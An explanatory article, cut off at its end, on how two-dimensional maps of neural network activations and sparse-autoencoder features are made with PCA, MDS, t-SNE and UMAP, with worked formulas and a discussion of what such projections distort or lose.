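# Two-Dimensional Maps of Neural Network Activations: How They Are Made and What They Lose

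## What is an activation space, and why flatten it?

An artificial neural network is a program that processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set by training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Researchers call the units that compute these numbers neurons, and the numbers activations. A network might take in a photograph and output a score for each of a thousand labels, or take in a text and output a probability for every possible next word. In between, it produces a great many lists of numbers that have no labels or units of measurement. One common way to inspect these lists is to flatten them into a two-dimensional map, on which inputs with similar activations should appear near one another.

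### From a layer's output to a point in space

Convolutional image networks run the same neurons over every patch of a picture. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied one such network, InceptionV1, which won the 2014 ImageNet contest in classifying photographs. Each neuron in a layer of InceptionV1 runs once on each of hundreds of overlapping patches of a photograph. The outputs of all the layer's neurons for one patch, in a fixed order, make up an activation vector of perhaps 512 numbers. A photograph therefore yields hundreds of activation vectors at one layer, and a different set at every other layer.

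A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a vector for every token. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues read vectors of 2,304 numbers from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Researchers can also record the output of a smaller component, such as an attention head, which is a part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. Chi, Wang and colleagues did this in *Activations as Features* (2025) with Meta's Llama-2-7b, which has 32 layers of 32 heads each. Every head produces 128 numbers per token.

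Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. In the same way, a list of 512 numbers specifies a point in a space with 512 axes, one for each neuron. This is the layer's activation space, the set of all activation vectors that the layer could in principle produce. Nobody can picture it, but the formulas for distance and angle work there as they do in two dimensions.

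### Distance, angle and neighbours

The Euclidean distance between two vectors *a* and *b* is the ordinary straight-line distance, with one squared difference for each coordinate:

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths. It is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, where ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, its distance from the zero point:

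$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Which of two vectors is closer to a third can depend on the measure used. Let *a* = (1, 2, 2), *b* = (2, 4, 4) and *c* = (2, 1, 2). The Euclidean distance from *a* to *b* is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and from *a* to *c* it is √(1 + 1 + 0) ≈ 1.41, so *c* is closer to *a*. By cosine similarity, *b* is closer, because it is *a* doubled and so points in the same direction. The similarity is 18 / (3 × 6) = 1 for *a* and *b*, and 8 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89 for *a* and *c*. If a vector's length records how strongly some pattern is present and its direction records which pattern it is, cosine similarity ignores the strength. Whether that is a good idea depends on what the researcher wants to know.

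A point's neighbours are the points closest to it, so they depend on which distance measure is used, as the example shows. Many projection methods begin by linking every point to its *k* nearest neighbours, where the researcher chooses *k*, and then work from the resulting network.

### Manifolds and intrinsic dimension

Flattening 512 dimensions into two sometimes works tolerably well because real data tend not to fill the space they sit in. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), notes that in many fields the data vary in far fewer independent directions than they have coordinates. The number of independent directions is the intrinsic dimension. The curve or surface along which the points lie is a manifold, a shape that looks flat from close up. The Earth's surface, for example, looks flat to someone standing on it.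 It sits in three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two, since latitude and longitude are enough to locate any point on it.

Karkada and colleagues worked out the shape of one such manifold exactly. How often two calendar months turn up together in text depends largely on the interval between them, and hardly on where in the year they fall. The researchers proved that in a word-embedding model, a simple model that learns one fixed vector per word from such co-occurrence counts, this regularity puts the months on a closed loop. Let *x* be the time of year, on a scale from −1 to 1. Along the directions in which the months differ most, a month's coordinates are, up to a common factor,

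$$\big(a_1\cos \pi x,\; a_1\sin \pi x,\; a_2\cos 2\pi x,\; a_2\sin 2\pi x,\;\dots\big),\qquad a_n\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off with the interval (the expression for *a*ₙ becomes exact as the number of evenly spaced words grows). The first two coordinates trace a circle, once around per year. The next two go around twice on a smaller circle, the two after that three times on a smaller one still. A single number locates any month, so the intrinsic dimension is one, and yet the loop bends through many dimensions at once. A plot of the first two coordinates shows a clean circle and leaves out all the smaller windings. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape in vectors from a large language model too, where the theorem itself does not apply.

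Counting straight axes is therefore different from counting intrinsic dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the straight axis along which the points have the largest variance (average squared distance from the mean), then the axis with the next largest variance at right angles to it, and so on. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to the roles that language models can play. They had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as *gamer* or *oracle*, and averaged the activation vectors over each role's responses. Depending on the model, it took between 4 and 19 axes to cover 70% of the variance among these averages. The researchers call that fairly low-dimensional, and it is compared with thousands of coordinates, but a two-axis PCA map would still omit more than 30% of the variance for every model. The role-play axes accounted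 for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in 18,777 of the models' ordinary replies to chat messages, so some of the apparent simplicity comes from the choice of what to average.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

Many current maps do not show activation vectors at all. They show features. Single neurons are hard to interpret: in a small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) took apart in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their working hypothesis is that a network packs more properties into a layer than the layer has neurons, by giving each property its own direction in activation space. Such a direction is a feature. To find the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite every activation vector *x* as a sum

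$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

in which *b* is a constant vector, each *dᵢ* is the direction of one feature, and *fᵢ(x)* is the strength of that feature in *x*. Training penalises both the error of the sum and the total strength of the features in it, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues rewrote a layer of 512 neurons mainly in terms of 4,096 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, went up to about 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with fewer than 300 of them active on an average token. Their sums recovered at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The remainder, up to about a third, is missing from any map of those features before the flattening has begun.

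Each point on a map of activations represents an input or part of one. On a map of features, each point represents one of the autoencoder's features, and two features lie close together if their directions are similar, even if they are never active on the same text.

### Making and reading a map

Researchers often analyse these vectors with statistics alone, but they have to think of a question before they can test it. De Bodt and colleagues defend flat maps as a way to find things nobody was looking for, and report that maps of their own data revealed clusters of retracted papers, wrong labels and duplicate samples. They add that people find it hard to discard a visual impression once it has misled them, and that a pattern found on a map is a hypothesis that still needs a separate test.

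Every map of this kind takes four steps: collecting vectors, placing them in the plane, illustrating their positions, and reading the picture. An early example is Andrej Karpathy's *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes* (2014). Karpathy collected a vector of 4,096 numbers for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, from a late layer that gives a single vector for the whole image. He placed the vectors by Euclidean distance with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbours together on the map. He then drew each photograph at its own point, so that a reader could see which pictures had similar vectors. In another version he filled a square grid by giving every position its nearest photograph. The layout was roughly round, so the photographs near the corners took up more room than they should have. Karpathy also pointed out that 4,096 dimensions cannot be laid out exactly in two. In a third version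 he marked the distortion, which few later maps do, by colouring the seams between adjacent photographs black where the original vectors were close and bright red where they were far apart.

Two-dimensional plots of many-dimensional data are much older than this. The earliest two-dimensional PCA plot that de Bodt and colleagues could find dates from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles. After 2014, researchers mostly changed which points they plotted and how they illustrated them. In 2019 Carter and colleagues replaced the photographs with activation atlases, which divide the map into cells and illustrate each cell with an image computed to match its average activation. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues used UMAP, another method that works from neighbours, to place 4,608 features from two autoencoders on one map. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal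 ideation in text, uses UMAP on feature directions in the same way and presents the map explicitly as exploratory.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) maps 36,864 features of a small model called SmolLM2 using written explanations of the features rather than the activations themselves. GPT-5-mini wrote a short explanation of each feature, based on the 16 passages that activated it most strongly, and the features were then placed by the similarity of their explanations. Closeness on this map therefore means that two explanations read alike, although the paper speaks of visualising the structure of the activations. Two features with quite different directions could sit side by side.

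Chi and colleagues asked whether the activations of language models reflect the quality of student essays. They drew a t-SNE map of 128-number vectors from the last token of the input, saw high-scoring and low-scoring essays gather in different regions, and took this as a sign that the activations strongly distinguish good essays from bad ones. The map illustrates this claim but adds little support for it. The better evidence in their paper is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the 128 numbers that predicted human grades on essay topics absent from the data used to fit it. Even the probe's results overstate how well the method works, because the researchers, as they acknowledge, picked the best attention head by its performance on the test essays.

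Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, relied less on their pictures. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories, then averaged the activations over the stories to get one vector per emotion. They sorted the vectors into ten groups before flattening and used a UMAP map only to display the groups, so the grouping does not depend on the layout. On a separate PCA map, the first axis ran from fear to joy and accounted for 26% of the variance, while the second ran roughly from calm to arousal and accounted for 15%. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, positions on the first axis correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81. This correlation checks the map against outside data, though the map omits 59% of the variance and the researchers regard the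 result as unsurprising.

### Where information can be lost

Losses can enter at five places, and it helps to keep them apart because they have different remedies.

The first is sampling. Carter and colleagues took one random patch from each of a million training photographs, avoiding the edges. An activation that arises only with other kinds of image cannot appear on their map, however good the layout. More data helps up to a point, and they found that 100,000 vectors were often enough, but more of the same data cannot add what the dataset leaves out. The choice of layer, token or attention head also limits which activations the map can show.

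The next step, placing, reduces each vector's hundreds of coordinates to two. Some information would be lost under any method, and some is lost because of the particular method used. Carter and colleagues warn that the result can be very sensitive to the settings, and that t-SNE and UMAP may give different pictures of the same vectors.

Researchers can average activations before placing them on the map, as with the roles and emotions, or afterward, as in the cells of an atlas. If two inputs produce the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), which neither input produced. When the activations in a role or cell differ widely, the resulting point or image may represent none of them.

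Illustrating a vector means replacing it with something a person can look at, such as a photograph, a computed image, or a sentence written by a language model. Sixteen example passages and a one-line description do not show what a feature does on the thousands of passages where it is weakly active.

People reading a map assume that nearby points are alike and distant points are different, whether or not the projection justifies it. On their map of InceptionV1, Carter and colleagues could trace a path from water to beach to rocky cliffs, with each image changing gradually into the next. The path is smooth on the map, but they caution that we don't necessarily know what route it takes through the original space.

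## How do projection methods decide where each point goes?

A projection method starts from the activation vectors, or only from the distances between them, and produces two coordinates for each vector. Most methods use a formula that scores every possible arrangement of the points, and the software searches for the arrangement with the best score. Anything the formula ignores can be wrong on the map without worsening the score, so readers need to know roughly which properties improve the score to understand what the map can show. In the formulas below, *xᵢ* is the activation vector of the *i*-th input, *yᵢ* is its position on the map, and *dᵢⱼ* is the original distance between *xᵢ* and *xⱼ*.

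### PCA: the flattest shadow

PCA allows only one kind of layout, the shadow that the points cast on a flat plane, and chooses the plane on which the shadow is most spread out. The software subtracts the mean vector *x̄* from every point and computes how each pair of coordinates varies together, which gives a table called the covariance matrix. It then extracts the two directions *u₁* and *u₂* along which the variance is largest (the leading eigenvectors of the matrix). A point's position on the map is

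$$y_i=\big(u_1\cdot(x_i-\bar x),\;\; u_2\cdot(x_i-\bar x)\big)$$

where the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. Each map coordinate is thus a weighted sum of the original ones.

By Pythagoras's theorem, a point's squared distance from the mean equals its squared distance from the mean on the map plus its squared distance from the plane. The sum of all the points' squared distances from the mean is the same whichever plane is chosen, so the plane that keeps the most variance also discards the least. If the variances along the principal axes of a four-dimensional dataset are 5, 3, 1 and 1, a PCA map keeps the first two, which make up 80% of the total.

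The share of variance that PCA's first two axes keep varies widely between datasets. De Bodt and colleagues applied PCA to measurements of gene activity in mouse brain cells, and the first two axes kept 49.1% of the variance. For 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers, they kept 6.6%. For human genomes, they kept 5.8%.

PCA can place two activations closer together on the map than they are in activation space, but never further apart. Two activations that look close may therefore be far apart in a direction that the map omits. On the genome map, for example, one group of people overlapped with others along the first two axes but separated from them along the third.

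PCA has some practical advantages over the other methods. Its solution is exact, so a second run gives the same map, except that an axis may be flipped. A researcher can also place a new activation vector on an existing map by applying the same weighted sums. The axes are meaningful too, so Sofroniew and colleagues could compare the first axis of their PCA map of emotions with human ratings. A UMAP map can be rotated without changing its score, so its horizontal direction has no fixed meaning.

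### Multidimensional scaling: matching the distances

Metric multidimensional scaling (MDS) drops the plane and lets the software put each point anywhere. The score, called stress, is the total squared difference between the original distances and the distances on the map:

$$\text{stress}=\sum_{i<j}\big(d_{ij}-\|y_i-y_j\|\big)^2$$

If two vectors are 5 apart in activation space and 7 apart on the map, that pair adds 4 to the stress. A layout with zero stress would reproduce every distance exactly.

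The software starts with some arrangement of the points and improves it in small steps, a procedure called gradient descent, because no formula gives the best layout directly. In effect, a spring joins every pair of points, with a natural length equal to their original distance. The springs push apart points that are too close on the map and pull together points that are too far apart, until the forces balance. An older variant, classical MDS, has an exact solution, and de Bodt and colleagues note that it gives the same result as PCA when the distances are Euclidean.

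Stress counts an error of 1 the same whether the original distance was 2 or 200. It also counts every pair of points, so the layout depends largely on pairs that are not neighbours. For example, 10,000 points form about 50 million pairs. If each point has 15 neighbours, at most 150,000 of those pairs, or 0.3%, are neighbours.

One remedy, Sammon mapping, divides each squared error by the original distance, so that errors in short distances count for more. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, objected that this gives too much weight to nearly identical points, because a tiny error in the distance between them adds a lot to the score. They wanted all short distances to matter about equally.

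MDS can also work poorly on activations and other high-dimensional data, because it fits the map to the distances between points, which tend to be nearly equal in such data. De Bodt and colleagues found that MDS turned the Wikipedia paragraphs into a fuzzy cloud with no useful structure, while t-SNE and UMAP maps of the same vectors had recognisable clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics.

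### t-SNE: turning distances into neighbour weights

t-SNE, short for *t*-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, does not try to reproduce distances. It converts them into weights that say how strongly each point counts as a neighbour of another, and then looks for a layout with similar weights. The weight of point *j* as a neighbour of point *i* is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

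The top of the fraction is a bell curve centred on point *i*, with width *σᵢ*. The bottom makes the weights around each point add up to 1.

Suppose a point has only two others around it, at distances 1 and 3, and the width is fixed at 1. The bell curve gives exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 for the nearer point and exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011 for the farther one. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.98 and 0.02. If the farther point moves to distance 6, its weight drops to about 0.00000003, which is so close to zero that moving the point to 60 or 600 would make no visible difference to the map.

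In practice the user does not set the width. The user sets the perplexity, and the software searches for the width at each point that produces it. Perplexity is computed from the entropy *H* of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

$$\text{perplexity}=2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

Perplexity works as a smooth count of a point's neighbours. If the point's weight is spread equally over *k* others, the perplexity is exactly *k*. If two neighbours have weights of 0.98 and 0.02, the perplexity is about 1.1, barely more than one neighbour. Van der Maaten and Hinton gave 5 to 50 as the typical range, and most current software uses 30 by default.

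If the perplexity is fixed at 1.5 and the other two points are at distances 1 and 3, the search finds a width of about 1.49, which gives weights of 0.86 and 0.14. If the farther point is at distance 6 instead, the width grows to about 3.11 and the weights are again 0.86 and 0.14. Doubling the farther point's distance therefore leaves t-SNE's input unchanged.

With only two other points, the perplexity completely determines the weights. With more points, the weights also depend on the relative distances, but not on their scale. Multiplying every distance by ten leaves the weights unchanged, as does adding a constant to all the squared distances, a property that Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) examine in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*.

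The two weights for a pair usually differ, because each point has its own width. t-SNE combines them into one:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

where *n* is the number of points. This also keeps outliers on the map in a meaningful way. A remote point may be nobody's neighbour, but its own weights still add up to 1, so its position always affects the score.

t-SNE can produce almost the same map with much simpler weights. In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) gave two points the same fixed weight if either was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and zero otherwise. Their map of 70,000 handwritten digits was almost identical to the one made with the original weights, so for that dataset, knowing which points were neighbours was nearly enough to make the map.

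### Heavy tails and the crowding problem

t-SNE also needs weights for pairs on the map. An earlier method, SNE, used a bell curve there too, and its points bunched up in the middle. The reason is a shortage of room. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, whereas doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by 1,024. A point in ten dimensions can therefore have an enormous number of others at moderate distances, and the plane has nowhere near enough space for them at those distances. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem. If the map shows the nearest points correctly, it has to place the moderately distant ones much too far out. In SNE each of those points then exerts a slight pull inward, and thousands of slight pulls crush the clusters together.

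Their solution was to use a curve that falls off more slowly on the map than in the original space:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l}w_{kl}}$$

The curve is a Student *t*-distribution with one degree of freedom, hence the *t* in t-SNE. It has heavy tails, meaning that it stays well above zero at long range. SNE's bell curve on the map, exp(−distance²), falls to 0.01 at a distance of about 2.1, while the heavy-tailed curve reaches 0.01 at about 9.9. A pair with a weak connection can therefore sit several times further apart on a t-SNE map without being pulled back together. This opens up space between clusters, so the gaps on the map are partly a product of the curve.

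### The objective, and the forces it creates

To compare the original weights *pᵢⱼ* with the map's weights *qᵢⱼ*, t-SNE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The score is zero when all the weights match, and it rises much more when the map separates true neighbours than when it puts unrelated points side by side. If a pair has an original weight of 0.1 and a map weight of 0.01, it adds 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23 to the score. If the original weight is 0.01 and the map weight is 0.1, the pair contributes about −0.02. The second error still raises the total score slightly, because the map's weights must add up to 1 and the excess weight is taken from pairs that should have more.

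Leaving out a constant, the objective splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log w_{ij}\;+\;\log\sum_{i\neq j}w_{ij}$$

The sum on the left becomes smaller when pairs with a large original weight move together. The term on the right becomes smaller when all points move apart, whatever their original weights. Gradient descent turns these two parts into forces. The gradient for point *i* is

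$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_j p_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)\;-\;4\sum_j q_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)$$

and each step moves the point in the opposite direction. The first sum then attracts it to its original neighbours, and the second repels it from every other point on the map. The points stop moving when the forces cancel out.

A layout in which the forces cancel need not be the best one. Half of a cluster can get stuck on the wrong side of the map, with other points in between. To reduce this risk, the software multiplies the attraction by a constant during the first steps, which is called early exaggeration. The clusters contract and leave empty space around them, so they can move past one another before they expand again. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, and the modern default is 12 for 250 steps. Early exaggeration affects only which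 of the many stable layouts the software reaches and how fast. As Li and Mossel (2026) explain in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, it does not change the objective, provided that the later steps run long enough.

Because every point repels every other, the computation grows with the square of the number of points, *N*, and the original program became impractical beyond about 10,000 points. In *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms* (2014), van der Maaten reduced the computation to the order of *N* log *N* by using tree data structures to approximate the gradient, which made maps of millions of points possible. UMAP uses a different shortcut, which has a surprising side effect.

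### UMAP: laying out a graph of neighbours

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives its method from topology, the mathematics of shapes under stretching. The method assumes that the data are spread evenly on a manifold. Where the data are visibly uneven, it rescales the distances around each point until the assumption holds. The computation is simpler than the theory. It builds a graph, a set of points joined by links of varying strength, and then arranges it in the plane.

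The software finds the *k* nearest neighbours of each point (15 by default) and gives each of these links a weight:

$$v_{j|i}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),\qquad \sum_{j}v_{j|i}=\log_2 k$$

Here *ρᵢ* is the distance from point *i* to its nearest neighbour, and the software chooses the scale *σᵢ* so that the weights add up to log₂ *k*. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, so every point stays connected to at least one other. Points outside the *k* nearest get a weight of zero.

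If a point has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, and *k* = 3, the weights have to add up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, which gives 1, 0.41 and 0.17. Neighbours at distances 10, 20 and 30 would get the same three weights, and so would neighbours at 101, 102 and 103. As in t-SNE, the actual distances are lost before the layout begins.

The link from *i* to *j* may have a different weight from the link back, so UMAP merges the two:

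$$v_{ij}=v_{j|i}+v_{i|j}-v_{j|i}\,v_{i|j}$$

If the two weights were the chances that two independent links exist, the combined weight would be the chance that at least one of them exists. For example, weights of 0.4 and 0.5 combine to 0.7.

On the map, UMAP uses nearly the same curve as t-SNE, with two extra constants that adjust its shape:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+a\,\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b}}$$

By default *a* is about 1.6 and *b* about 0.9. McInnes and colleagues state the loss, the score that the software should make as small as possible, as a cross-entropy between the two sets of weights. Without the terms that do not depend on the map, it is

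$$-\sum_{i\neq j}\Big[v_{ij}\log w_{ij}+(1-v_{ij})\log(1-w_{ij})\Big]$$

The first part pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Unlike in t-SNE, the weights do not have to add up to 1 over the whole map, so the software can work on one pair at a time without recomputing a total.

### The loss that UMAP really optimises

Almost all pairs in a large dataset are unlinked, and computing the repulsion between all of them would be slow, so UMAP samples them instead. It goes through the links, selecting each with a probability equal to its weight, and moves the two ends of a selected link together. It then picks a few points at random, five by default, and pushes one end of the link away from them. Programmers often approximate long sums this way to save computation, and it is harmless if the average is correct.

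In UMAP it does not. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out the average effect of the sampling. The attraction has the intended strength, but the repulsion between two points should have a weight of 1 − *vᵢⱼ*, which is almost always close to 1, and in fact has a weight of

$$\frac{(s_i+s_j)\,m}{2n}$$

where *sᵢ* is the total weight of the links at point *i*, *m* is the number of random points drawn per link, and *n* is the size of the dataset. With 15 neighbours, *sᵢ* is typically about 3.9. For 100,000 points and *m* = 5, the formula gives about 0.0002, some 5,000 times weaker than the published loss specifies. In a dataset on the cells of the worm *C. elegans*, the researchers found an average intended weight of 0.9999 and a largest actual weight of 0.0043. (Strictly speaking, the average step of the standard program does not follow from any loss at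 all. Damrich and Hamprecht obtained theirs after a small change, also moving the randomly drawn points, which made no qualitative difference to the maps.)

Such weak repulsion changes the goal of the layout. For a linked pair, the best map weight under the effective loss is

$$w^*_{ij}=\frac{v_{ij}}{v_{ij}+(s_i+s_j)m/2n}$$

With the value of 0.0002 from above, a weak link of 0.1 has a target of 0.998 and a strong link of 0.9 has a target of 0.9998. In both cases, the software pulls the two linked points toward nearly the same position. The target therefore depends almost entirely on whether two points are linked, rather than on how strong the link is.

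Damrich and Hamprecht tested this by inverting the weights, so that each worm cell was linked most strongly to the most distant of its 30 neighbours and most weakly to the nearest. The map looked much the same, and if anything slightly better. In another experiment, they gave UMAP 1,000 points that formed a broad ring in two dimensions and started it from the correct layout, but it squeezed the ring almost to a line. They calculated UMAP's published loss for this result and got about 70,000, compared with about 63,000 for a layout that scatters all the points infinitely far apart. UMAP had therefore not minimised its published loss, though the layout with the lower loss would have been useless.

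The sampling may not be a mistake. A dataset of 100,000 points has about 5 billion pairs but at most 1.5 million links, so full-strength repulsion would overwhelm the attraction. Damrich and Hamprecht conjecture that UMAP makes good pictures because the sampling happens to bring the two forces to a comparable size.

Böhm and colleagues had reached a similar view from experiments. They ran t-SNE on the handwritten digits, keeping exaggeration on throughout. Without exaggeration, the ten digits formed ten clusters with little space between them. At a factor of 4, the clusters shrank, wide gaps opened, and the similar-looking digits 4, 7 and 9 moved together, as did 3, 5 and 8. The result closely resembled a UMAP map. At a factor of 30, all the clusters joined up. They conclude that t-SNE and UMAP differ mainly in how they balance attraction and repulsion, and that strong attraction shows continuous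 structures better, while strong repulsion shows separate clusters better and keeps more of each point's neighbours.

With still more attraction, t-SNE approaches an older technique called Laplacian eigenmaps, which minimises the sum of *vᵢⱼ*‖*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*‖² over all links, under a constraint that stops the points from collapsing into one. This problem has an exact solution. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) derives the connection for UMAP. The attraction term contains the logarithm of 1 + *a*‖*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*‖² (with *b* set to 1), which is almost equal to *a*‖*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*‖² when the points are already close together. The attractive half of UMAP's loss is then almost the same as the loss of Laplacian eigenmaps, up to a constant factor. The title slightly overstates the connection, because the approximation holds only for close neighbours and UMAP's loss also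 has a separate repulsive half.

### Distances or neighbours

Of these methods, only the scaling methods aim to preserve distances. Metric MDS does so directly, and PCA does so because it is equivalent to classical MDS. t-SNE and UMAP aim to preserve neighbours, and they discard most of the information about how far apart the points were before they start to arrange them. If cluster A on a t-SNE map is 10 centimetres from cluster B and 20 centimetres from cluster C, the objective does not imply that A differs twice as much from C as from B.

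De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. They counted how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours stayed neighbours on the map, and measured how well distances on the map correlated with the original ones. As expected from the formulas, t-SNE did best on neighbours, while PCA and MDS did best on distances.

Which kind of method is better depends on the data and the question. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, the closest of the four datasets to network activations, the neighbour methods were clearly more useful. t-SNE even separated individual countries within a larger region of paragraphs about countries. On the mouse brain cells, PCA and MDS clearly showed the three major classes of cell, whereas t-SNE and UMAP showed about a dozen smaller families but not which families belonged to the same class. t-SNE might therefore suit someone who wants to know whether a layer of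 a network distinguishes dog breeds. To find out whether animals and vehicles are farther apart in that layer than dogs and cats, it would be better to use PCA or MDS, or to compare the distances directly without a map.

Standard t-SNE and UMAP do not produce a rule for placing new points. They adjust the positions of the points they are given, so adding an activation later requires a further procedure. Some versions, including Parametric UMAP, train a neural network to place the points. Damrich and Hamprecht derived a slightly different effective loss for Parametric UMAP, with the same tendency towards yes-or-no links.

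### What the starting layout changes

MDS, t-SNE and UMAP all improve a layout step by step, and a different starting layout can lead to a different final map. The starting layout most affects how whole clusters are arranged. If no links join two clusters, only repulsion acts between them, and the score hardly depends on which one is on the left, so they tend to stay roughly where the early steps put them.

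The original t-SNE started from a tiny random cloud of points. UMAP starts from a Laplacian eigenmaps layout, which already places related regions near one another. McInnes and colleagues wrote that UMAP "arguably preserves more of the global structure" than t-SNE. Many users credited the algorithm, but Kobak and Linderman, whose work Damrich and Hamprecht discuss, attributed the advantage to the starting layout and showed that t-SNE captures more of the large-scale structure from a similarly informative start. Some newer t-SNE programs therefore begin with a PCA map shrunk to a very small size. The choice between informative starts seems to matter less. Böhm and colleagues saw no qualitative difference on their datasets when they started UMAP from PCA instead of its usual layout.

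A map that starts from random positions is still usable for looking at individual clusters, but there is little reason to trust its large-scale arrangement unless the same arrangement appears from other starting positions.

### What the neighbour count and minimum distance change

The neighbour count in UMAP and the perplexity in t-SNE set how large a neighbourhood the method uses around each point. According to McInnes and colleagues, a map made with few neighbours captures fine detail but loses the overall picture, and the graph may break into disconnected pieces. With many neighbours, the large shapes become clearer but the fine detail is averaged away. Low settings can also make sampling noise look like structure. UMAP with a small neighbour count produced clumps from points scattered at random in a cube.

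UMAP can misplace small groups of activations. If a dataset contains only 8 activations of a rare kind and the neighbour count is 15, each of the 8 has at most 7 neighbours of its own kind. At least 8 of its links therefore go to other kinds of activation, however distant they are. Because UMAP treats weak links almost like strong ones, these outside links can pull the group into a region where it does not belong.

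At the other extreme, a perplexity of *n* − 1 or more makes every point an equal neighbour of every other. Li and Mossel proved that the best t-SNE layout then puts all the points in the same place. Van der Maaten and Hinton reported that results change little within the usual range of 5 to 50, but de Bodt and colleagues recommend trying several values.

UMAP's minimum distance affects only the curve for pairs on the map and has nothing to do with the original data. The software sets *a* and *b* so that the curve stays close to 1 up to the minimum distance and falls off beyond it, so there is little benefit to placing linked points any closer than that. A low value packs points into dense clumps, while a high value spreads them out enough to be seen individually. The tightness of a cluster on a UMAP map therefore depends partly on this setting, which McInnes and colleagues call "an essentially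 aesthetic parameter".

### What the choice of metric changes

The choice of distance measure comes first and can change every later step. As the earlier example with three vectors showed, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can give the same point different nearest neighbours, which would change the links in a UMAP graph. The layout step that follows does not use the original vectors, so it cannot correct an unsuitable measure.

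If all the vectors have the same length, Euclidean distance and cosine distance rank neighbours identically, because for vectors of length 1 the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. If the lengths vary a lot, Euclidean distance tends to separate strong activations from weak ones even when they point the same way. McInnes and colleagues used Euclidean distance for their images and biological measurements but cosine distance for 3 million word vectors. Researchers can't choose the distance measure in PCA, but they can rescale the vectors beforehand.

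Individual coordinates can also dominate the distances between points. A neuron whose output varies ten times as widely as another's contributes a hundred times as much to the average squared distance, so it has more influence on PCA and on the neighbour lists. Dividing each coordinate by its spread removes this imbalance, but it also amplifies neurons that hardly vary and may carry mostly noise.

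Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE or UMAP to save time and suppress noise. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced their data to 30 dimensions, Böhm and colleagues reduced the digits to 50, and Damrich and Hamprecht started from 100 for the worm cells. The map then reflects which points are neighbours in the reduced data, not in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues warn that this can alter the result, especially when PCA discards much of the variance, so a description of a map should state the number of dimensions kept as well as the perplexity or neighbour count.

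## How is an activation atlas built?

An activation atlas divides a t-SNE or UMAP map into cells and fills each cell with an image computed from its average activation. These small synthetic images form a mosaic, with animal heads in one area and fruit in another.

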